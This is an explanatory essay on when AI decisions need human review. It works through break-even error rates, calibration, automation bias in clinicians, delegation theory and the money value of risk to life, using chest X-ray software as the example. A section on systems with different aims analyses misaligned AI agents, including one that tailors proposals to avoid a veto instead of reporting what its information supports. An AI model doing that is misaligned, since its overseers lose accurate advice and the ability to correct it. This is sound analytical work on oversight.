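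*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. The paper replaces *r* with the probability that a figure is still wrong after review, which has the advantage of counting mistakes that reviewers introduce. If software gets 80 figures wrong in every 100,000, a reviewer who corrects all 80 but mistypes 100 others leaves the records worse than before.

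### When review is weak

The break-even rate rises as review gets worse, so software is more likely to qualify to act alone in a hospital with careless radiologists. It qualifies only because review is less useful there, and it still misses as many abnormalities. The table compares three arrangements for software that misses 15 abnormalities per 100,000 cleared X-rays, again with invented costs.

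| Arrangement | Review, per X-ray | Missed diagnoses, per X-ray | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software acts alone | $0 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Hurried review, catches half | $10 | $7.50 | $17.50 |
| Careful review, catches 90% | $12 | $1.50 | $13.50 |

Dropping the hurried review would save the hospital $2.50 per X-ray, but spending $2 more on each reading would save it $4. Before removing review, an organisation should find out how good its review could be and how much it would cost to improve it.

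A company that minimises expected loss will send fewer cases to human reviewers if they are less reliable, but a company that has promised its customers a success rate may have to send more. *READY or Not* (2026) tested 496 policies for when companies' AI agents should pass a case to a person, and each policy had to reach a set overall success rate. When the assumed success rate of human review fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases that went to a person rose by 23 percentage points, and 311 of the policies ended up sending every case to a person. More cases needed review because each reviewed case contributed less towards the target.

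### Letting the system handle the easy cases

The formula so far gives an all-or-nothing answer: review every decision or review none. (That changes if unreviewed errors feed into later actions, in which case, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* showed in 2026, it can be cheapest to review a share of them.)

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave a similar problem to 540 sessions of Anthropic's Claude, each of which had to check a draft written by an AI. Each session was told that a full check took 27 minutes and an undetected error would waste 10 hours, so checking everything saved time on average if the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5%. Nearly every session checked either everything or nothing, and the switch from nothing to everything came near that threshold. At a 5% chance of error, where skipping the check would waste an expected 30 minutes, 54% of the sessions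 checked every line. Sessions that looked up just one line picked the faulty one about twice as often as they would have by chance, so a partial check can be worth the time if the reviewer has some idea where to look.

The system may also be able to estimate how likely it is to be wrong in a given case. In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for pattern-recognition machines that can reject a case instead of classifying it. The machine should go ahead when *p*, its probability of being wrong about that case, is below *c*/*L*, and otherwise refer the case to a person. This is the break-even formula with a perfect reviewer, applied to one case at a time. With an imperfect reviewer, the limit is *c*/(*rL*), as before.

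Suppose software clears 100,000 X-rays, including 15 with a missed diagnosis that a radiologist would catch. Having the radiologist read every X-ray costs $1 million, while reading none costs $1.5 million in missed diagnoses. The software's confidence is high for 80,000 of the X-rays, which include 3 of the misses, and lower for the other 20,000, which include 12. If the software handles the 80,000 alone, the 3 misses cost $300,000 and having the radiologist read the other 20,000 costs $200,000, for a total of $500,000. That is half the cost of reading everything.

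Armesto and Kolb proposed that an agent should need more confidence for more severe actions, and Chow's rule can be used to calculate how much. If the reviewer is perfect, the required confidence is 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of a review and *L* is the cost of an error. With a $10 review, that is 99% when an error would cost $1,000 and 99.99% when it would cost $100,000.

Reviewers may not have time for every doubtful case. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that an organisation with time for only *k* reviews should refer the *k* cases with the largest expected saving, or fewer if fewer than *k* have a positive expected saving. Each extra review is then expected to save no more than the one before it. The paper also shows that referral improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system on the cases referred. A reviewer who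 is more accurate overall may not meet this condition, because a blurred X-ray that the software misreads may also be hard for a radiologist to read.

### Calibration

Chow's rule depends on the accuracy of the system's stated confidence. A system is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it is right in 98% of the cases where it states 98% confidence. Consider two programs that read invoices, where a review costs $5 and an error costs $100. With a perfect reviewer, a program should act alone if its chance of error is below 5%. Each program states 98% confidence on each of 1,000 invoices.

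| | Calibrated program | Overconfident program |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices it actually gets right | 98% | 90% |
| Loss if it acts alone | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of reviewing all 1,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Both programs report a 2% chance of error, so under Chow's rule both act alone. This saves $3,000 with the calibrated program, but with the overconfident one it costs twice as much as review would have.

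The usual way to correct stated confidence is to group past cases by it, count the errors in each group, and replace the stated figure with the observed one. For serious errors this takes a lot of data. The X-ray software needs a chance of error below 1 in 10,000 to act alone. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take 30,000 X-rays without a miss, all of them read with that level of stated confidence. Drift could then make the correction out of date.

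Calibration alone does not make a system useful. If 3 in every 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, software that reports a 0.3% chance of abnormality for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but does not help the hospital decide which X-rays to refer. The probability must also apply to the thing being decided. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns that good probabilities for small pieces of text don't automatically give a good probability for the whole document. Small error rates add up across the figures on an invoice, as they do across an agent's steps.

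### Weighing misses against false alarms

A single loss *L* is too crude if false negatives and false positives differ in cost. Let *M* be the loss from a miss, *F* the loss from a false alarm, and *p* the probability that the patient is ill. Treating the patient as healthy has an expected loss of *pM*, and treating the patient as ill has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*. The software should therefore raise the alarm when

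*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the software should flag everyone with more than a 10% chance of illness.

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin built a method for judging medical tests on this threshold in 2006, called *decision curve analysis*. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 10% is willing to do up to nine needless biopsies for each cancer found. Each needless biopsy therefore counts as minus one ninth of a cancer found. For any threshold *t*, the *net benefit* is

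net benefit = true positives − false positives × *t*/(1 − *t*),

usually divided by the number of patients. The table applies it to two invented tests, for 1,000 patients of whom 200 have cancer.

| Policy | Cancers found | Needless biopsies | Net benefit at a 10% threshold | Net benefit at a 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy everyone | 200 | 800 | 111 | −143 |
| Follow test A | 190 | 400 | 146 | 19 |
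| Follow test B | 150 | 100 | 139 | 107 |
| Biopsy nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Test A correctly classifies 59% of patients and test B 85%, but test A is the better choice for a doctor with a 10% threshold. At a 30% threshold, test B is far better. The decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, so doctors who disagree about how bad a missed cancer is can see whether their disagreement affects the choice of test. It may not, because one test may be best across the entire range. The method needs only the ratio of *F* to *M*, so nobody has to express either in money. Net benefit leaves out the cost of a doctor's time, so a hospital choosing an autonomy level would have to subtract it separately.

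Software set to miss very few abnormal X-rays can still leave radiologists many normal ones to read. According to Nash and colleagues, software that caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays correctly cleared only 28% to 67% of normal ones. A hospital using it would still pay a radiologist to read between a third and nearly three quarters of its normal X-rays.

### How many errors reviewers catch

People who review an AI system's decisions usually see its answer, which can influence them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. If this bias is strong, *r* may be much lower than one would expect from the reviewer's skill.

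The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. We can use the share of correct ratings on those 12 as *r* to calculate a break-even rate for the X-ray example.

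| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Break-even misses per 100,000 X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 40 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 22 |

Mammograms differ from chest X-rays, so the last column only shows how much *r* can matter. A system that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is also far worse than any a hospital would buy. Errors are much rarer in practice, which could make reviewers more trusting or less attentive. Vasilev and colleagues suggest that reading long runs of normal X-rays already makes radiologists more likely to miss an abnormal one.

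Language models seem to have a similar effect, even on doctors who know about the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of AI training. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large.

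The way an AI presents its advice also matters. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians, nearly all qualified dermatologists, answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. The AI raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the AI's, but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 such cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where one did. The researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random, so the questions with convincing sources may also have been harder. Still, sources meant to make the AI's answers easier to check may have made its wrong answers more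 persuasive.

Other studies find weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. Of 560 assessments made with AI support, 38 (about 7%) changed from the right side of a clinical cut-off to the wrong side, and 29 changed from wrong to right. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, though it seemed to make the errors larger. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI alarms reduced the number of brain scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 19 of 30 to 7. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable with or without the alarms, but the study had only nine readers in total, so it provides little evidence about experienced readers in general.

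*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found evidence to the contrary. A radiologist gave a second opinion on mammograms first read by either an AI or another radiologist. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI, perhaps because radiologists trust a colleague more than a machine. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because at the chosen setting the AI raised more false alarms than the second readers corrected.

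With results this varied, no organisation can safely take *r* from someone else's experiment. An organisation can measure its own *r* from the known errors it slips in during full review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends this kind of test, and notes that a person who never overrides a system known to make errors is not reviewing it. It also recommends that reviewers practise the task without the AI, have enough time for each case, and record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

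Software can also help reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with AI advice that was wrong in three of them. Half the physicians also saw the AI's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Such software is an example of the third option, making review better, and would add little to *c*.

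### Systems with different aims

The calculations above treat errors as accidents, but an AI system might also make a choice its user would reject because its goals differ slightly from the user's. Companies usually buy AI from a vendor that has already trained it towards certain values. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after such training, using business decisions with two defensible options. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. Some of that rigidity is deliberate, since it also stops the model from recommending harmful things. But the company using the model did not choose those values and can't fully change them with better instructions.

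*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) presents an economic model of a human version of this problem. A principal can ask a better-informed agent for advice or let the agent decide. The principal does better by delegating as long as the conflict between their aims is small relative to the principal's uncertainty.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager has to set a budget. The right figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the agent knows it, and the agent always wants 10 more. If the manager delegates, the budget is 10 too high. If she ignores the agent and picks 50, she is wrong by 25 on average. She could also ask for advice, but an agent who expects her to follow it will inflate the figure, and she knows this. In the standard model of such advice, the most the agent can credibly tell her is whether the right figure is above or below 30,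 which leaves her wrong by 14.5 on average. Delegating is therefore the best of the three options. But if the agent wanted 30 more, the manager would do better to pick 50 herself.

Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. An agent that expects a veto has reason to propose what the principal will accept instead of what its information supports. This is an argument against requiring approval before a system acts, but it applies only if the system anticipates the veto and adjusts its proposals. The user also needs to know roughly how far the system's aims differ from their own. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) shows that when the expert's bias is uncertain, the decision maker may prefer advice to delegation. Uncertain bias is the more realistic assumption for an AI system.

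*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models a principal who is unsure what an AI agent believes, what it wants, and what options it will have. The paper finds that handing over every possible decision requires the agent's preferences to be almost identical to the principal's, but handing over one kind of decision can be sensible even if the agent's aims are noticeably different.

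They begin with an agent that has the same aims as the principal. By a theorem that Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021, she should be willing to delegate every decision to it only if she has *total trust* in its beliefs. For any quantity *X* and any number *t*, this means

E(*X* | the agent expects *X* to be at least *t*) ≥ *t*,

where E is the principal's own expectation. If she learns that the agent expects a project to earn at least $1 million, she must then expect at least $1 million herself.

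When aims differ too, total trust in the agent's beliefs is not enough to justify delegating every decision. The agent must prefer one action to another whenever the principal would, if she knew exactly what the agent believes and wants. To prove this, suppose they would disagree about some pair of actions. One can then construct a decision in which the choice matters only in the situation where they disagree. The agent picks the wrong action there and makes up for it nowhere else, so the principal should not delegate that decision.

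The proof assumes that the principal and the agent both maximise expected utility, that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and aims, and that it may choose either way when indifferent. It also assumes that any two actions can be combined into a new one, which takes the first if some event happens and the second if it doesn't. This last assumption makes the result strict because it ensures that the awkward decision always exists. Real organisations don't delegate every conceivable decision, so the theorem is best taken as a warning against unlimited permission. Herrmann and colleagues admit that real AI systems may not maximise expected utility. They argue that this makes delegation harder to justify, since the conditions are so demanding even for agents that do.

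For a single kind of decision, the principal can compare average outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, Alice may open a box that is equally likely to be worth −5, 3 or 8 points to her. She always opens it and gains 2 points on average. Bob can first rule out one value that is not in the box. But opening it also gives him, and not Alice, either a bonus of 4 points or a penalty of 3, with equal probability. Alice's averages, calculated from the paper's list of outcomes, are as follows.

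| Who decides | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|
| Alice | 2.00 |
| Bob, if he wanted exactly what Alice wants | 2.33 |
| Bob, with the bonus or penalty | 1.92 |

Bob's information gains Alice 0.33 points, but his different aims lose her 0.42, so she should decide for herself. If his bonus or penalty were only half a point, he would make the same choices as someone who shared her aims, and she should delegate to him.

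An agent may also have options that the principal lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call its *reach*. In another example, Bob judges boxes exactly as Alice does but has access to two extra boxes, both of them good. If each person faces one of their available boxes at random, Alice averages 0.67 points when she acts herself and 1.9 when Bob acts for her. She would gain from delegating even if Bob kept one point. Reach can also do harm, since an agent with the power to sign contracts might agree to bad terms.

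To make any of these comparisons, the principal needs some idea of the agent's aims. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she could learn these aims by delegating repeatedly and comparing the results with her own, though they note that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. Small trials may also fail to reveal a difference in aims that affects only large decisions. For example, an agent that handled every $50 purchase well might spend $50,000 in a way the principal would not have chosen.

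## Putting a money value on the risk of death

In the X-ray example, the loss from a miss, *L*, was an invented $100,000. A realistic figure has to include a value for the risk of death. Transport and environmental regulators use such values when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Health services count years of life instead of lives. A hospital can reach opposite conclusions about whether its software may report X-rays alone, depending on which method it uses.

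### The value of a statistical life

If 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,420 to remove it, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent an average of one death. Economists call that total the *value of a statistical life* (VSL). The $14.2 million figure is the official American value for 2025, from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date. Officials multiply the VSL by the number of deaths a new rule is expected to prevent and compare the result with the rule's cost.

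The term "value of a statistical life" (VSL) has confused both the public and officials, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016). A VSL is a price for small reductions in the risk of death, not the worth of a particular person. Someone who pays $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would hardly accept $14.2 million for certain death, and probably could not raise that much to escape it. The guidance assumes that people will pay five times as much to remove five times the risk, but only while the payment is a small part of their income. The VSL is therefore better suited to the X-ray case, where each patient's risk of dying from a miss is tiny, than to an operation that kills one patient in ten.

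Thomas Schelling introduced the term in a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". Until then, economists who valued lives had usually added up what a person would earn, which made a retired person's life worth almost nothing. Schelling instead asked what reducing the probability of death was worth to the people who might die. On this view, the hospital should base the value in its calculation on the trade-offs that patients themselves would make between money and risk, not on its legal bills.

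Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, traces the problem to a 1950 RAND study for the US Air Force. RAND's analysts looked for the best mix of bombs and bombers for an attack on the Soviet Union. They left out the value of aircrews' lives because it seemed impossible to quantify, which in effect priced those lives at zero. Their calculations favoured large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, and the Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious.

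Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot and Schelling's student, studied the value of a pilot's life in two ways in his 1963 dissertation. He calculated from the cost of a bomber's ejection system that the Air Force valued a pilot's life at $1.17 million to $9 million or more. He also found that pilots accepted an extra risk of death of roughly 2 to 5 in 1,000 a year for $2,280 in additional pay. Carlson did not convert this second finding into a value per life, but Banzhaf works out that it implies between $491,000 and $983,000. The first method measures what commanders would pay to protect pilots, while the second uses the pilots' own choices. Schelling's argument supports the second, even though it gives the lower value here.

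### How economists estimate it

Nobody sells a reduction in the risk of death on its own, so economists infer its price, most often by comparing wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $900 more. Workers who take the riskier job accept $900 for the extra risk, which implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $9 million. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so researchers use statistical models to separate the effect of danger on pay from the effects of factors such as occupation, region and union membership. Other researchers look at what people pay for safer cars, or ask them in surveys what they would pay to be safer.

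Wage studies use real decisions, but they assume workers know how dangerous their jobs are. They also cover only people in work, while many patients who need a chest X-ray are old or ill. Researchers can survey anyone about any risk, but the questions are hypothetical, and people often fail to offer proportionately more for a larger reduction in risk. If someone would pay $500 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000, and also $500 to remove a risk of 2 in 10,000, their VSL is either $5 million or $2.5 million, depending on which answer is used.

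The US Department of Transportation relies on wage studies alone. In 2013 it identified 15 that used a complete count of American workplace deaths, and kept nine. Their estimates ran from $7.2 million to $12.8 million in 2012 dollars, with an average of $9.1 million. It rejected two studies because their results, $21.7 million and $36.2 million, were implausibly high, and four others because they covered too narrow a group, measured risk less accurately or gave no overall estimate. Including the three rejected studies that gave an overall estimate would raise the average to $12.4 million.

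Every year the department adjusts its 2012 figure for inflation and for growth in real earnings:

VSL now = VSL then × (*P* now / *P* then) × (*I* now / *I* then)^ε,

where *P* is the price level, *I* is real income, and ε is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. The department sets ε at 1, while the overall estimates it cites range from 0.5 to 1.6. The increase from $9.1 million to $14.2 million therefore reflects higher prices and earnings, and no new evidence about how people value risk. The underlying wage data are more than twenty years old.

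Banzhaf (2022), in *The Value of Statistical Life*, combined the results of earlier reviews, each of which had pooled many studies. The table compares his estimate with the values three American agencies were using, all in 2019 dollars.

| Source | Central value | Low and high values |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Health and Human Services | $10.8 million | $5.1 million to $16.5 million |
| Department of Transportation | $10.9 million | $6.5 million to $16.0 million |
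| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | $11.2 million | $1.8 million to $26.9 million |
| Banzhaf | $8.0 million | $2.4 million to $14.0 million |

The last two ranges are 90% intervals, while the departments chose theirs to illustrate how much the value might vary. The agencies' central values are close together, but this confirms them less than it might seem, because the EPA's value is based on studies published between 1974 and 1991.

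The most serious doubt concerns unpublished results. A researcher who finds that dangerous jobs pay less, or no more, may suspect a mistake and leave the result out, so the published average will be too high. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles found that correcting for this bias reduces the average estimate from wage studies by 70% to 80% (*Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, 2012). Masterman and Viscusi attribute about 90% of the average survey estimate to the same bias. A 75% reduction would turn $14.2 million into about $3.6 million.

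*The Role of Publication Selection Bias in Estimates* finds no statistically significant bias among newer wage studies that use the full count of workplace deaths. The Department of Transportation uses only studies of this kind, so the largest corrections probably don't apply to its figure. But a bias could exist without being detected, and the department tells analysts to repeat their calculations with a lower and a higher VSL. These would now be about $8 million and $20 million if they were set in the same proportions as in 2016.

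### Should a child's life count for more?

The Department of Transportation uses one value for everyone, whatever their age or income. In April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household products, issued guidance telling analysts to also test their results with a value of $26 million for people under 18, twice the adult value. In February 2026 the Commission withdrew the guidance and went back to a single value, and it explained why in the Federal Register (2026).

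The evidence for doubling the value for children was thin. It came from four surveys, several of them by the same researchers, whose participants included parents in Milan and Orlando, Florida. The surveys asked about deaths from illness, not from faulty products, and some of the differences between children and adults were not statistically significant. Lisa Robinson of Harvard, who had co-written the research that the Commission relied on, had warned that the ratio was uncertain. She also thought it unrealistic for the value of a person's safety to halve on their eighteenth birthday. The economists Thomas Kniesner and Kip Viscusi suspected that the Commission could pick whatever multiple made a regulation look worthwhile.

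The Commission also noted that presidential orders now require independent agencies to follow common federal guidance, and that a court had recently struck down one of its rules partly because of errors in the cost-benefit analysis. These are reasons for a regulator to be cautious, but not evidence about how much people value children's safety. Even if the surveys are too weak to justify a multiplier of exactly two, they may still be right that parents would pay more to protect a child. The Commission says it can give children priority openly, as a matter of policy, without changing the VSL.

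Using a lower value for older people has been no more successful. The EPA tried this in 2003, reasoning that older people had fewer years left to lose. Critics called it the "senior death discount", and the agency dropped it after an outcry in Congress.

Using a single value per life also involves a judgement about age, though a less visible one. If a death counts as $14.2 million at any age, each remaining year counts as $1.42 million for someone with ten years left and about $200,000 for a child with seventy years left. Anyone who thinks a year should count the same for both needs a method that values each year of life lost instead of each death.

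### Quality-adjusted life years

A *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY) is one year in full health, or a longer time in worse health that counts as equal to it. Health economists score each state of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death, using surveys that ask the public how good or bad different conditions would be. Suppose patients on the current treatment live for two years at a score of 0.5, which is 1 QALY, and patients on a new drug live for four years at 0.7, which is 2.8 QALYs. If the drug costs £45,000 more than the current treatment, each of the 1.8 extra QALYs costs £25,000.

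A health service then needs a *cost-effectiveness threshold*, the most it will normally pay for one more QALY. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which medicines to fund, used a range of £20,000 to £30,000 for over twenty years. In April 2026 NICE raised the range to £25,000 to £35,000 on the government's instructions. If the drug in the example cost £60,000 more than the current treatment, its price per QALY would be about £33,000, above the old range but within the new one. NICE's committees don't apply the threshold automatically. They also listen to patients and clinicians, and they accept much higher costs for treatments of very rare diseases.

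NICE (2025) expected the change to add three to five approvals a year to the roughly 70 it already made. The first two of these approvals were for a brain cancer and a rare stomach cancer, according to the UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026). The government agreed to the increase as part of a trade deal in which the United States dropped tariffs on British medicines for at least three years. It says the deal will protect jobs and encourage companies to launch new drugs in Britain sooner.

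### What the money would buy elsewhere

If the NHS's budget is fixed, the money for a new drug has to come from other care. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* reports a 2015 University of York estimate that an extra £10 million of ordinary NHS spending produces 773 QALYs, or one for every £12,936. The government's health department uses £15,000 per QALY when it assesses new policies. On the York estimate, spending £10 million on a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY gains 333 QALYs for the patients who receive it and loses 773 among other patients. Those other patients wait longer for a scan or a clinic appointment, and nobody can trace the delay to the drug.

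In *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (*BMJ*, July 2026), Cross, Claxton and Hill calculate that the deal will cost the NHS in England £44.7 billion by the end of 2036 and lead to about 229,000 additional deaths. Their estimate assumes that ministers meet their targets for spending on new medicines without giving the NHS more money. If taxpayers covered the cost, these deaths would not follow, but they would have less to spend on other things. Prevention may offer even better value. In *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25% is the wrong decision*, Edwards (2026) cites York research suggesting that £3 billion spent on public health could produce 618,000 QALYs, at under £5,000 each.

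The ABPI represents pharmaceutical companies, which gain from a higher threshold, and its case for one starts with inflation. In *Benchmarking the UK's cost-effectiveness threshold*, it says the British threshold would be £48,300 if it had kept up with prices, and puts the international average at £33,400. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) reply in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* that the threshold should measure how much health the NHS can produce with its next pound. That amount depends on which services the NHS would cut and how much patients need them, so the threshold need not rise with prices. They also argue that NICE's original range was never based on such a measurement.

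The measurement is uncertain. Zamora and Towse (2022) list estimates from £5,000 to £18,317 per QALY, all below even the old range. *Beyond the Margin* raises a more basic objection to the York method, which measures the health the NHS gains or loses when its spending changes slightly. If managers pay for a new drug with badly targeted cuts, the average cost of a QALY across the whole NHS may be a better guide, and that could be higher than NICE's new limit. This is a fair point about how hospitals save money, but badly targeted cuts may also hit very effective services, and funding the drug would then do even more harm elsewhere.

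Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "threshold". One is *willingness to pay*, what people would give up in other spending for an extra year of healthy life. The British Treasury's guide to appraising public projects uses £70,000 per QALY, as ABPI's *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* notes, and the VSL also measures willingness to pay. The other is *opportunity cost* within a fixed budget, which the York researchers measure. Britain can value a healthy year at £70,000 while its health service produces one for £13,000. The gap would be an argument for increasing the NHS budget, but until that happens, paying £70,000 for a QALY would take more than five away from other patients.

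Ministers chose NICE's new range in a trade negotiation, and it does not clearly match either meaning. It is lower than the Treasury's value and about two to three times the York estimate.

### A threshold applied to medical AI

Health economists have begun to apply these methods to AI systems. A study listed among York Health Economics Consortium's *Publications* examines GI Genius, software that helps doctors performing a colonoscopy find growths in the bowel, some of which could become cancer. The researchers simulated the lifetimes of patients in England who have the procedure because of suspicious symptoms. In the simulation, adding the software saved an average of £69 and gained an average of 0.046 QALYs per patient, equivalent to about 17 days in full health.

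The gain depends on how many growths doctors would otherwise miss. The researchers took the effect on detection from a trial that compared colonoscopies with and without the software. They then varied their assumptions about how often colonoscopy misses disease, what happens to patients whose cancer it misses at first, and how experienced the doctor is. None of these changes made much difference. But when they varied all the uncertain inputs together, the software was cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY in only 53% of simulations.

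These results are compatible. If a QALY is worth £20,000, the average net benefit is 0.046 × £20,000 + £69, or £989 per patient. A health service that decides by average net benefit should buy the software, but 0.046 QALYs is only about 17 days in full health, and modest errors in the inputs can turn such a small gain into a loss. A larger trial might be worth its cost before the NHS buys the software for every hospital.

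The study also evaluates software that helps a doctor, the lowest of the four autonomy levels. If the hospital removes the doctor's check, it saves money but its patients lose some health. The threshold, usually the most the hospital should pay for each QALY gained, then becomes the least it should save for each QALY lost.

### The X-ray case with lives priced

As before, a radiologist's reading costs $10. Assume that the radiologist would catch every miss, that 2% of misses are fatal, and that a patient who dies loses ten QALYs. Leave out all other harm for now. Using the VSL, the expected loss from a miss is

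*L* = 0.02 × $14,200,000 = $284,000,

and the break-even error rate is

$10 / $284,000 ≈ 3.5 misses per 100,000 cleared X-rays.

With QALYs, at an assumed $50,000 each, the result is very different:

*L* = 0.02 × 10 × $50,000 = $10,000,

$10 / $10,000 = 100 misses per 100,000.

In the three large studies described earlier, 80 to 100 of every 100,000 X-rays the software cleared were abnormal. That is more than twenty times the limit for letting it act alone if the hospital uses the VSL. If the hospital uses QALYs instead, the software in Russia and the United Arab Emirates could act alone, and the software in India is borderline. Even a hospital that knew the software's error rate exactly would therefore have to choose between the two measures before deciding whether to keep the radiologist.

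The two break-even rates differ by a factor of 28, partly because of age. The VSL is estimated from workers, who might have 40 healthy years ahead of them, whereas these patients have ten. Spread over 40 years, $14.2 million is $355,000 per QALY, so counting years instead of lives explains a factor of four. The remaining factor of seven is the ratio of $355,000 to the assumed $50,000 per QALY. A better estimate of life expectancy would close only part of the gap.

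A British hospital would face the same problem if it used official British figures. The table uses a cost of £10 per reading and keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Value of one QALY | Where it comes from | Break-even misses per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| £70,000 | Treasury guide | 71 |
| £35,000 | Top of NICE's new range | 143 |
| £25,000 | Bottom of NICE's new range | 200 |
| £12,936 | York estimate for the NHS | 387 |

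At 80 misses per 100,000, the hospital should keep the radiologist if it uses the Treasury's value and let the software act alone if it uses any of the others.

It can help to calculate the cost of preventing a death before choosing a value. Having a radiologist read 100,000 cleared X-rays costs £1 million. If the radiologist catches 80 misses, 2% of which would have been fatal, the review prevents 1.6 deaths, at £625,000 each. Cross and colleagues put the cost of preventing a death through existing NHS services at £153,000, so the same £1 million spent there would prevent six or seven deaths. In the American version, the cost is $625,000 per death. That is well below the $1.8 million at the bottom of the EPA's range, and below the $3.6 million that remains after a 75% correction for publication bias, so the dispute over that bias does not affect this decision. The US Department of Transportation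 recommends a similar calculation so that officials can see whether a rule is worthwhile at any plausible VSL or only at an extreme one.

Counting non-fatal harm strengthens the case for review. Suppose that in another 10% of misses the patient loses half a QALY, through a harsher treatment or a longer illness. At $50,000 per QALY, this adds $2,500 to the expected loss from a miss, and the break-even rate falls from 100 to 80 per 100,000, which is the rate in the Emirates study. With the VSL, non-fatal harm changes little, because the break-even rate was already low. The Department of Transportation values a "moderate" injury at 4.7% of a VSL, and if 10% of misses did that much harm, the break-even rate would fall from 3.5 to 2.9 per 100,000.

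The value the hospital should use depends on what happens to the money it saves. Where patients wait more than a month for a report, dropping the review of cleared X-rays frees radiologists to read others. Other patients benefit, so a value based on opportunity cost is appropriate. If the hospital dismisses the radiologists and keeps the savings as profit, no other patient gains, and the hospital should use what its own patients would pay to keep the review. At 80 misses per 100,000, each patient's risk of dying from a miss is 1 in 62,500. With a VSL of $14.2 million, removing that risk is worth about $227 to the patient, while the review costs $10.

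## Objections to pricing life, and ways to decide without a price

When a hospital weighs a $10 reading against a $227 benefit to a patient, it puts a price on that patient's risk of death. Some critics think nobody should do this. Others would allow a price but think economists calculate it unfairly. The philosopher John Taurek doubted that it makes sense to add up deaths.

### Life has no price

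Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, attack the $6.3 million that American agencies then used as the value of a life. Their argument is:

1. Human life is not a commodity, and no sum of money is equal to it.
2. Cost-benefit analysis has to express everything it compares in money.
3. So cost-benefit analysis cannot weigh deaths against costs.

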